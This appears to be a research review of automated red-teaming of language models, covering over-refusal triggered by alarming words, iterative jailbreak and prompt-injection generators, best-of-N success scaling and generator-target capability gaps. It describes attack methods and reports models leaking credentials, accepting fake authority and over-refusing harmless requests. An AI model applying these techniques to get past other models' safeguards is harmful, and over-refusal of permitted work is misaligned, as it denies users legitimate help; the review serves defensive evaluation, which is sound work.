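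A model can refuse most of a set of prompts and still be close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Qwen3.5-4B refused one set of harmless OR-Bench prompts 93% of the time, yet swapping in a single synonym lowered that rate by 28 points. A better measure is to apply the same internal change to different prompts and compare the results. When the researchers subtracted three times μ from this model's internal state, refusals of the harmless OR-Bench prompts fell by 22 points, from 89%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell by only 4 points, from 99%. The model's refusals of harmful requests depended on much more than an alarming word.

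A model that stops refusing a prompt also doesn't necessarily give a harmful answer. In the synonym test on harmful prompts, the share of answers that the classifier marked as harmful rose by at most 4 percentage points in any model, far less than refusals fell. Some of the new answers may have redirected the user without explicitly declining the request, and the refusal judge would not have counted those as refusals.

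Kwon's comparison is also limited because the harmful requests without trigger words were different requests, not edited versions of the others, and many were still blunt. One example, about committing insider trading, names the crime without using a listed word. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench relies heavily on overt phrases, some built entirely from neutral words, and that over 45% of its requests are nearly identical to another request in the set, so 120 of them amount to fewer than 120 separate tests. Kwon's result shows that models can refuse harmful requests that lack the listed words, but not whether they would refuse the same requests in discreet language.

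### Small changes around a refused request

An average can hide a few unstable requests among many stable ones. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, looked for such requests in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Heverin started with about 65 harmful requests that each model had refused and made 25 variations of each request, for example by giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail requested or making the question hypothetical. The variations were fixed, with no feedback from one to the next, and Heverin graded the answers by hand.

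GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But GPT-4o fully or partly answered at least one variation of 28% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 32%. If every variation had been equally likely to get an answer, about 67% and 74% of the requests would have had at least one of their 25 variations answered. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, for which the models answered about four of the 25 variations on average.

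The outcome depended heavily on the kind of material requested and only slightly on the kind of variation. When the request was for the text of a ransomware note, Heverin recorded failures in 16% of variations for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-4.1. Neither model failed when the request was for malware code. This supports Kwon's emphasis on the content of a request, though the models may have been responding to whether the output was prose or code as well as to its danger.

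Some of the variations asked for a more general or less practical description, so a partial answer may have been a reasonable response to a milder request. Heverin also did not resubmit the original requests 25 times, so the failures include any that would have occurred by chance. The concentration of failures still matters for anyone who tests a model with one prompt per request, because a single refusal does not show whether the model would refuse that request consistently.

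### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Kwon's probe detected little sign of harm in many questions that the model refused. An earlier paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), explains how that can happen. It examined three open chat models at the last word of the user's message and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it, just before the answer begins.

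At the end of the user's message, the models' internal states grouped requests by whether they were harmful. After the formatting markers, the states grouped requests by whether the models went on to refuse them. Harmless requests that the models refused were therefore close to other harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second. Harmful requests that the models answered were close to other harmful requests at the first position and to answered harmless requests at the second.

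To test whether harmfulness and refusal were different signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, pushing the model's internal state in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes". Pushing it in the refusal direction still produced "no", which is both the correct answer and the one closest to a refusal. The refusal direction could therefore make a model decline a request without changing its assessment of whether the request was harmful.

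*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual model, where the harm signal was clearest in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal grew towards the late layers and was almost at right angles to the harm signal. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3.5-4B detected a harm word early, but that most of the word's effect on refusal was added in the later layers.

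Refusals can depend on harm even if the two directions are at a right angle, because one layer can detect harm and a later layer can respond by changing different numbers. In an earlier version of the study, Kwon concluded that refusals ignore harm after finding a near right angle between the directions on XSTest. Kwon withdrew the conclusion because XSTest contains so many harmless questions with alarming words that the apparent refusal direction was partly a direction for those words.

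Kwon then searched for a single direction that would predict refusal among requests that were all harmful. The test used 70 requests under conditions where Qwen2.5-1.5B refused some and answered others. The best single direction ranked a refused request above an answered one about 73% of the time, compared with 85% for a probe that used the whole internal state. Adding Kwon's calculated refusal direction did almost nothing to restore refusals. In SmolLM2, a single direction did as well as the full probe, so the result may not generalise.

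This can be true even though Zhang and colleagues raised and lowered refusals with one direction. They built that direction from differences between harm words and neutral words, so it needs to account only for what a word adds, while Kwon was looking for the whole decision on harmful requests. A model can have one fairly simple route by which alarming words push it towards refusal, while its response to actual harm is spread over many directions.

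*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests (over-refusal) and how often it complied with harmful ones. If refusals depended on one signal and one threshold, the correlation would be negative, because more cautious models would refuse more requests of both kinds. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and Airavata, the model that over-refused most, still complied with 11.7% of harmful requests.

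The differences between models can be even larger on specialised material. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models the same set of biology research prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. The set included riskier prompts, so some refusals were appropriate, but three of the models wrongly refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests.

### How training creates refusal markers

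Zhang and colleagues did not test what causes the word effect, but two training experiments suggest that it comes from the examples used to teach models to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, observe that a harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video is partly a request for help making a video. A training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing.

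Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each harmful training request into a harmless one that kept as much of the original as possible. For example, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became a question about opening one legally. They call these harmless versions refusal triggers. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed. The model refused 4% of the harmless versions before training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone.

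Mixing in ordinary instructions, at 80% of the training weight, reduced this rate to 71%. It fell further as the researchers made the harmless versions less like the training requests, to 45% for the loosest rewrites. Over-refusal therefore depended on how closely a request resembled the harmful training examples. That resemblance included subject and structure as well as vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of individual words.

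Kim and Kim came closer to isolating the effect of individual words. They took 256 harmful training requests, each containing one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In one version of the training data, the responses to requests containing "drug" opened with a stock refusal, while the other responses just explained the danger. Four more versions did the same for the other words. They then tested the model trained on each version with 50 harmless questions for each word.

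Training a model with refusals for one chosen word lowered its compliance on that word's questions by 6 points for "kill", 10 for "drug", 12 for "steal", 16 for "shoot" and 24 for "money", compared with a model trained on explanations alone. Models trained with refusals for other words also lost 18 points on the "money" questions, so little of that fall was specific to the word. With 50 questions per word, 6 points is only three answers. But compliance fell for all five words, and the researchers had deliberately made each word a marker of refusal by changing about 51 training responses.

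A stock opening can make a model refuse safe questions even when the opening doesn't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 44% of XSTest's safe questions, little better than with the usual apology. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance to 55%. Among explanations with no stock opening, those that named the specific action and its danger did best, at 80%.

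Xue and colleagues tried to break the association by also training on the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. After training with the ordinary instructions, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems and 57% of a set of everyday questions. With the harmless versions, it refused 1% and 21%. It had refused 5% of the everyday questions before any safety training, so the method reduced the added refusals but did not eliminate them.

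The matched examples also made the model somewhat less safe. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, it failed to refuse 8% of the time, compared with 1.4% after training with the ordinary instructions and 86% before safety training. With harmless examples that were less like the harmful ones, the model failed to refuse harmful requests less often, 3% to 4% of the time, but it refused more of the everyday questions, 55% to 60%.

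## What repeated rounds add: a benchmark of 21 agent scenarios

Most of the experiments on wording and harm used fixed prompts, so they can't show what a generator gains by reading the target's answers and trying again. Jain and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the target a job, such as answering support tickets, reviewing code or listing the tasks agreed at a meeting. The generator controls part of what the target reads, for example one vendor's email, and tries to make the target break a rule of the job.

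Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both generator and target, which makes nine pairings. Each pairing ran five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs of up to 15 rounds each. After every round, the generator received its earlier attempts, the target's replies and what a scoring program had extracted from them. Each attempt started a new conversation with the target. The scoring program took the place of the discriminator, and in most scenarios it checked a specific field in the target's output, such as whether a paper that should be rejected had the verdict "accepted".

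The conference abstract reports success in 0% to 1% of runs on the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, depending on the target. The full paper lowers the 15-round figures to 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, because 13 runs had ended on apparent successes that did not meet its final criteria. Across all three targets, 3 runs had succeeded after one round, 35 after three, 48 after five, 85 after ten and 108 after fifteen. The count was still rising when the runs stopped, so the final percentages depend on the 15-round limit.

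### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A generator that learned nothing would also succeed more often with 15 tries than with one. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 15, this is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%, which is in the middle of the published range.

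The first-round results are too sparse to rule this explanation out. Against Gemini, 3 of 315 first attempts succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent tries would be 13%, not far below the observed 16.8%. All 315 first attempts failed against Opus, and all 315 failed against GPT-5.4. Those results are still compatible with a success rate as high as 1.2% per try, which would give a 17% chance over 15 tries, more than the observed figure for either model.

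Repetition is a weaker explanation for the timing of the successes. If the attempts in a run were independent and equally likely to work, the first round would on average produce at least as many successes as any later one, because the easiest cases would drop out first. But the first round produced 3 successes, and the next two together produced 32. Independent attempts would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand times. Something changed after the first round, but not necessarily because the generator learned. With 14 more attempts available, it may use its first message to probe the target instead of attacking it.

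### A control without history

The full paper includes a more direct test on three scenarios. Jain and colleagues gave the generator 15 attempts in two conditions, one with its usual history and one without its earlier attempts or the target's replies. Opus and GPT-5.4 served as generators and targets. The generators succeeded in 13 of 36 runs with the history and in none of 36 without it.

Repetition alone would need a success rate of about 3% per attempt to produce 13 successes in 36 runs. At that rate, 36 runs without a success would be practically impossible. The history therefore made a real difference in these scenarios. The size of the difference is less certain, because zero successes in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.6%, and two of the 13 successes were approvals of code that the generator had already repaired. Opus was the generator in 11 of the 13 successes.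 All three scenarios had produced successes in the main experiment, so the result may not hold for the other 18.

Without a history, the control's generator can't learn from the target's replies, but it also can't tell which prompts it has already written, so it may produce much the same prompt 15 times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own tests for *Depth, Not Breadth*, where a hundred supposed tries were one attempt repeated. A third condition, in which the generator saw its own earlier prompts but no replies, would show how much of the benefit comes from feedback and how much from avoiding repeats.

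Jain and colleagues replayed 62 of the successful runs, sending the same prompts in the same order to all three models, three times each. The prompts worked in 67% of trials on the original target and in 12% of trials on the other two models. Far fewer successes would have recurred if they had depended on rare, lucky answers from the target, which suggests that most of the luck or skill was in finding the prompts. The low rate on the other models could be because the generators had adapted to their targets, or because the targets simply had different weaknesses.

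The generator also benefits when the target has no memory of earlier rounds. With Opus as the generator in three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs against such targets. When the targets kept the conversation and the researchers left the generator's instructions unchanged, the number fell to 17, and it fell to 8 when the instructions correctly described the target as having a memory. A series of similar refused attempts in one conversation gives the target more evidence of an attack than a single attempt, which may look innocent. An outsider can often avoid this by opening a new conversation.

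### When starting over works better

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 study of monitors meant to detect requests to misuse Gemini in cyberattacks, found the opposite. The study's generator had up to ten turns to get a harmful request past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer from the target. Its history included whether each earlier attempt had evaded the monitor and whether it had obtained a harmful answer. The researchers ran the loop 20 times on each of 100 requests.

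They then calculated what would have happened if the generator had repeatedly made a fresh first attempt. If M of the 20 first attempts at a request succeeded, the estimated chance of success within T independent tries is 1 − (1 − M/20)^T. Added up over the requests, this estimate was higher than the loop's actual success rate for every number of turns above one. If anything, the calculation underestimates the success of repetition, because it assigns a zero chance to any request with no success in 20 first attempts, even though the true chance may be low rather than zero.

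Improving the generator's instructions raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%, but repetition still did better than the loop. The loop beat repetition slightly only when the generator also saw three random successes and failures from other runs. The researchers considered the gain too small to justify the extra cost and used single-turn attacks for their main results. They point out that their finding doesn't contradict the results for PAIR, because Chao and colleagues never compared it with simple repetition.

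The difference in first-round success may explain why the two studies disagree. In the Gemini study, a fresh start worked about one time in five, so feedback had to improve later attempts a lot to justify the extra turns. In the agent benchmark, first attempts almost never worked, so repeating them achieved little. A history of earlier attempts can also do harm if it keeps the generator varying an approach that has already failed. This would fit the small improvement when the generator saw attempts from other runs, though neither study tested it directly. PAIR compromises by using many short conversations, which combine some feedback with frequent fresh starts.

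A generator can also apply what it learns on one task to others. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate a computer and can encounter malicious instructions in a forum post. After a failed attempt, a model analysed the failure and added a general lesson to a library that the generator used for every later task. With up to ten attempts per case, the attacks succeeded in 54% of 50 cases on Claude Opus 4.6, 24% on the newer Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmark's fixed, hand-written attack succeeded in 4% of cases on Opus 4.8 and 0% on Gemini.

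Those comparisons mix learning with extra attempts. If every attempt had a 4% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in 34% of cases, more than the 24% that the loop achieved. Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence with a second set of 50 cases, built around a task that was not used in the learning. They stopped updating the library and compared it with the hand-written one they had started from. The lessons raised success rates by 8 to 20 percentage points, although the generator received no new analysis of its failures during the test.

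### Several generators and different weak points

The benchmark's abstract says that three generators together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The full paper revises this to between 1.7 and 2.2 times and adds that the three together had three times as many runs. The comparison is a weak measure of diversity because it counts two successes as distinct if their text differs at all. No two generators wrote the same successful prompt, so the combined total is the sum of their separate totals. The best generator would probably have scored higher than the three combined if it had received all the runs.

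The number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is a better measure of breadth. It can be calculated from the results Jain and colleagues give for each pairing.

| Target | Successful prompts, best generator | Successful prompts, all three | Scenarios reached, best generator | Scenarios reached, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
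| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

When Gemini was the target, the other two generators succeeded in three scenarios that the best generator had missed, but when Opus was the target they added none. A generator that is weak overall can still find a fault that the others miss. GPT-5.4 had the fewest successes as a generator, 17 in 315 runs compared with 53 for Opus. But in a scenario where the target works as a merchant in a game, GPT-5.4 succeeded in three of five runs against itself and all five against Gemini, while Opus never succeeded there against any target.

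The targets also had different weak points, even when their overall rates were similar. The overall rates for Opus and GPT-5.4, 7.9% and 9.5%, are not statistically different. But in one scenario, where the target is a coding assistant with another user's password in its context, attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 runs (60%) against Opus and 1 of 15 (7%) against each of the other models. In one reply, Opus declined to share another user's credentials, then printed the password while explaining a point about formatting.

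With only 15 runs per target, the 60% could reflect a true rate from 36% to 80%. When the test was repeated with 60 runs per target, the rates were 50% for Opus, 10% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini. Gemini's weak point was a scenario in which the target decides whether to accept a conference paper and the generator writes the authors' rebuttal. Gemini accepted false claims of authority in the rebuttal and approved the paper in 26 of 60 runs, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. A company choosing between these models would need to know which scenarios resembled its own product, because the average would be a poor guide.

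### Why averages depart from the formula

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to a single goal with a fixed chance of success. A benchmark averages over many goals, and using their average chance in the formula overstates the average result whenever the goals have different chances of success. This table shows three invented benchmarks in which the first attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

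| Tries per goal | Every goal at 1% | One goal in ten at 10%, the rest at 0% | Chances spread smoothly, with many close to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 91% |

In the second benchmark, success stops rising once the attacker has reached all the vulnerable goals. In the third, it keeps rising but slows down, because the goals that remain are increasingly the hard ones. (The chances there follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 and 99. The share of goals still unreached after N tries is then 99/(99 + N).)

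In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this to explain a puzzle in earlier data. On each of 159 harmful requests, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But the average failure rate across requests followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same factor. They proved that this pattern appears when enough requests have a chance of success per attempt close to zero, and that the distribution of those chances near zero determines how steep the power law is. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average decline.

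This makes it possible to predict the result of many attempts from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the success rates of individual requests. If S(n) is the share of requests reached within n tries, their estimate for a larger number N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α,

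where α comes from the fitted distribution and is smaller when more requests have chances close to zero. With 100 tries per request, their predictions for 1,000 tries were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate was wrong by 12 points, largely because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible.

The number of tries can even change which of two attacks works better. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to a request's text with a model trained to write additions to it, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target. The trained model did better on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. Testing each request only once would have made the less dangerous attack look like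 the main threat.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the law's exponent changed as the number of tries grew. Biroli's alternative assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so each tenfold increase in tries removes a larger fraction of the remaining failures than the last. The two models differ little over small numbers of tries, but at very large numbers a fixed power law would make a target look safer than it is. Biroli's model, fitted on up to 100 altered versions of each request, predicted the results for 10,000.

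All of this work assumes that the attempts are independent, and Biroli says that the model does not cover iterative attacks such as PAIR. The curves therefore cannot predict the agent benchmark's results at 100 rounds from its results at 15, because the loop might find better prompts than independent sampling would, or it might get stuck.

### Refusal rates need a number of attempts

If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a test with one attempt per request, a defender still doesn't know how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. The model may have a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, in which case 69 independent tries give the attacker an even chance of success on any given request. Or it may always answer one request in a hundred and never answer the others, in which case more tries gain the attacker nothing.

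A defence that stops more individual attempts can still fail on more goals when attempts are repeated. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, an open model. The first stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the second stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, the first had failed on 12 goals and the second on 10. The second defence let through about 20 times as many attempts, but they were concentrated on fewer goals.

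A useful report of a refusal rate includes the number of attempts per request and the share of requests that were ever answered. For a loop, readers also need to know what feedback the generator received, whether the target model remembered earlier rounds, and how the result compares with the same number of independent attempts. More attempts also give a faulty judge more chances to record a false success, so a high success rate after hundreds of attempts needs closer checking than the same rate after one.

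## Stronger generators and stronger targets: two studies of model pairs

The agent benchmark compared only three models, too few to show how a generator's general ability affects its success. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of generator and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable generators obtained more harmful answers, and more capable targets gave fewer.

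### How ability affects each role

The generators were 22 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The targets were the original versions of those models and seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every target received Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt.

Model pairs were tested on 50 goals from HarmBench with up to four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. PAP rewrites a request in a range of persuasive styles without feedback, and Crescendo approaches the request gradually over a conversation. Each attack had about 25 tries per goal, and a separate classifier judged every answer afterwards. A pair's success rate was the share of goals that its best attack achieved.

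Safety-trained models often refuse to act as generators, so Panfilov and colleagues first trained all 22 models not to refuse. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. The training changed scores on it by at most 4 percentage points, although some models lost up to 18 points on a test of following instructions.

A generator's average success across targets rose almost in a straight line with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). The highest success rate that any generator achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the best generator's score, and quickly beyond that. With four early Llama models excluded, the target's exam score accounted for 83% of the variation in this highest rate.

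Success rates also rose with generator ability on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests on which the researchers ran only PAIR. Every generator succeeded more often there than on HarmBench, so the absolute rates depend heavily on which requests a study uses.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues wanted one number for how much stronger the generator is than its target. A plain difference in exam scores would treat an improvement from 20% to 30% as equal to one from 89% to 99%, which is arguably a much bigger step. They therefore converted each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit,

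logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50% and stretches the scale towards both ends. The step from 20% to 30% raises the logit by 0.5, and the step from 89% to 99% raises it by 2.5. The capability gap is

gap = logit(generator's score) − logit(target's score),

so it is positive when the generator is more capable. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results of all its generators:

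logit(success rate) = k × gap + b.

The line becomes a logistic curve when converted back to percentages. This S-shaped curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. The slope k measures how much a better generator helps. The intercept b determines the success rate when the two models are equally capable.

Llama-3.1-8B is a typical target. It scored 41% on the exam, and its fitted line has k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The strongest generator, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 62%, so the gap is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85. The line gives 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80, which corresponds to a success rate of 69%. Against the same target with the same safeguards, Llama-3.2-1B, a weak generator that scored 19%, has a gap of −1.09 and a predicted success rate of 12%.

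For a single target, the gap changes only when the generator changes, because the target's score is constant. The slopes are therefore good evidence that stronger generators do better, but they can't show that more capable targets are harder to attack. That conclusion depends on comparing targets, which differ in safety training as well as capability.

Success depends on the target as well as the gap, since the fitted values of b run from −4.15 for Llama-2-7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5-32B. A generator exactly as capable as its target would succeed on about 2% of goals against Llama-2-7B and 95% against Qwen2.5-32B. Even without the four early Llama models, the range is 18% to 95%. The gap predicts how success changes as generators improve, but a tester still needs results from the target itself, or from a closely related model, to know how high the success rate is.

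A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family came close to the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had left out of the fit. All of those models scored higher on the exam than any generator in the study.

### What the exam leaves out

The early Llama models (the three Llama 2 sizes and Llama-3-8B) resisted attacks far more than their exam scores would suggest. Llama-2-13B scored only 26% on the exam, yet its fitted line predicts that even the strongest generator would achieve about 10% of goals. Panfilov and colleagues propose two causes, Llama 2's known tendency to refuse harmless requests and training against attacks that Llama-3-8B seems to have had. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so the extra resistance came from how Meta trained particular releases.

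A general knowledge exam doesn't measure safety training, but its scores still predict resistance in most models, perhaps because newer models tend to be more knowledgeable and more carefully trained to refuse. The computing power a developer uses for safety training might be a better measure, but developers rarely disclose it.

The exam suits generators better, because they have to understand a goal, interpret a refusal and write something different. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social sciences and related subjects such as psychology, and less with scores on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good generators rely on persuasive skill. The evidence for this is thin, because models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, and a multiple-choice psychology question doesn't test persuasion.

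### Replacing the discriminator

In most of these experiments, the same model served as both generator and discriminator. To separate the two roles, the researchers ran PAIR with two fixed generators, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tried discriminators of different strengths. More capable discriminators agreed more closely with the final judge, but the share of goals reached within 25 tries hardly changed.

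When the researchers counted only the prompt that the discriminator ranked highest for each goal, success rose with the discriminator's capability. A more capable discriminator was thus better at recognising the best attempts, but it did not lead the generator to write better ones.

The result may not extend to TAP, where a poor discriminator could throw away promising prompts. Both generators were also fairly weak, and a stronger one might make better use of accurate feedback. The researchers judged all 25 answers afterwards, so the discriminator's mistakes mattered less than they would for an attacker who stops as soon as it reports a success.

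### What 97.14% means

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used a simpler arrangement with no separate discriminator, so the generator had to judge the target's replies itself. The generators were four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B), which write out a plan before they reply. Each generator held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets on each of 70 harmful requests. The target could see the whole conversation.

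The reported overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any reply to it, in any of the 36 pairings of generator and target, received the highest score on a six-point harm scale. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total. If the conversations had been independent, a 9.4% chance of success in each would have been enough to produce the same overall rate.

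The results for individual targets are more useful, although each still combines conversations with all four generators. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to two of the 70 requests (2.86%), and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 63 (90%). The preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gives 95% intervals of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude and 80.8% to 95.1% for DeepSeek, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The rates for the other targets were 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34% for o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o, and 71% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B.

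General capability doesn't explain this order well. Llama 3.1 70B was older than most of the other targets but more resistant than all but one of those just listed. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, however, it was an easy target, and the strongest generator had a fitted success rate of about 85% against it. The two studies used different requests, attacks and standards of success, so a model's place in the order may depend as much on the test as on the model.

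Hagendorff and colleagues also put the 70 requests to the targets directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, three of 70. The conversations produced many more, but they also allowed more chances, with 40 replies per request from each target instead of one.

A second control used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the generator. It obtained 900 replies on ten of the requests, and only four received the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to high success rates, but this is too broad, because Panfilov and colleagues' generators were ordinary chat models and the better ones often succeeded with PAIR and TAP. Reasoning may matter more when a generator has to plan a whole conversation without the structure those methods provide.

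Reasoning was not sufficient either. Of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B reached the top score on only 13% of requests across all nine targets, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The generators ran without supervision, but their detailed instructions included persuasion strategies. A brief order to get past the target did not appear to work. Most of the persuasion the researchers later identified in the conversations came from the detailed instructions, and the generators added little of their own.

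### Generators that refuse or give up

Some of these differences reflect the generators' tendencies as well as their abilities. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew after obtaining a harmful answer, sometimes citing ethical concerns. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking, while Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail. Qwen3 235B often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the harmful answer. Targets refused in 2,003 of their 6,300 replies to it, compared with 801 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

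Most of the instruction-tuned models that *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried as generators refused the task. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright and sometimes filled in every field of the required form without writing a real attack, which could produce a long exchange that never tested the target. Because of these failures, the study used only generators from the Qwen3 family.

Generators' tendency to refuse varies between model families. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused about 25% of the time as the generator, and a version with a weakened refusal mechanism refused 7% of the time. The researchers saw no such refusals from Qwen models.

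A generator's refusals can make its target look safer. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study with five conversations per target, the generator's refusals used up three of the ten turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a generator refuses to make a quarter of the planned attacks and succeeds in 40% of the rest, a study that counts every planned attack will report a 30% success rate. Studies can avoid this problem by reporting the generator's refusals separately.

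Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals beforehand, so their results measure ability alone. Hagendorff and colleagues measured ability and willingness together, which is closer to the situation of someone who can use only a commercial model. But an attacker who can modify an open model can remove its refusals, so training hosted models to refuse the generator's role limits casual misuse more than it limits a capable attacker.

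### Pairs of 2026 models

Both studies describe models from 2025 or earlier. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran a similar comparison at Google DeepMind with much newer models. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The hidden instructions were for a harmless action unrelated to the agent's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor, so the targets' refusal of harmful requests did not affect the results.

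Sixteen copies of the generator worked together on each of 100 scenarios and shared notes, and a program scored each attempt. This table gives the percentage of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 queries.

| Target | Generator: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Generator: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Generator: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generator: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
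| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

The strongest generator, Gemini 4 Argon, did best against every target, which agrees with the findings of Panfilov and colleagues. The three Flash models differed little from one another. With up to 320 queries, Argon succeeded against itself in 34% of scenarios and against every other target in at least 90%.

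The targets fit the 2025 trend less well. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score highly on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest generator got past them in over 90% of scenarios. Capability alone evidently did not protect them. Training against prompt injection probably contributed to the Gemini models' greater resistance, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of their general ability.

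Argon also needed less help than Hagendorff and colleagues' generators had. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, supplying strategies that had worked before raised the success rate of the weaker generator, 3.8 Flash, from 9% to 27%, but raised Argon's only from 65% to 66%. When the generators started without any strategies but could carry lessons from one scenario to the next, 3.8 Flash reached 39% and Argon reached 95%.

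Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill in cybersecurity may predict its success as a generator. Across five models, higher scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software faults, mostly went with more successful attacks. Five models are too few to show whether ExploitBench predicts success better than a general exam does.

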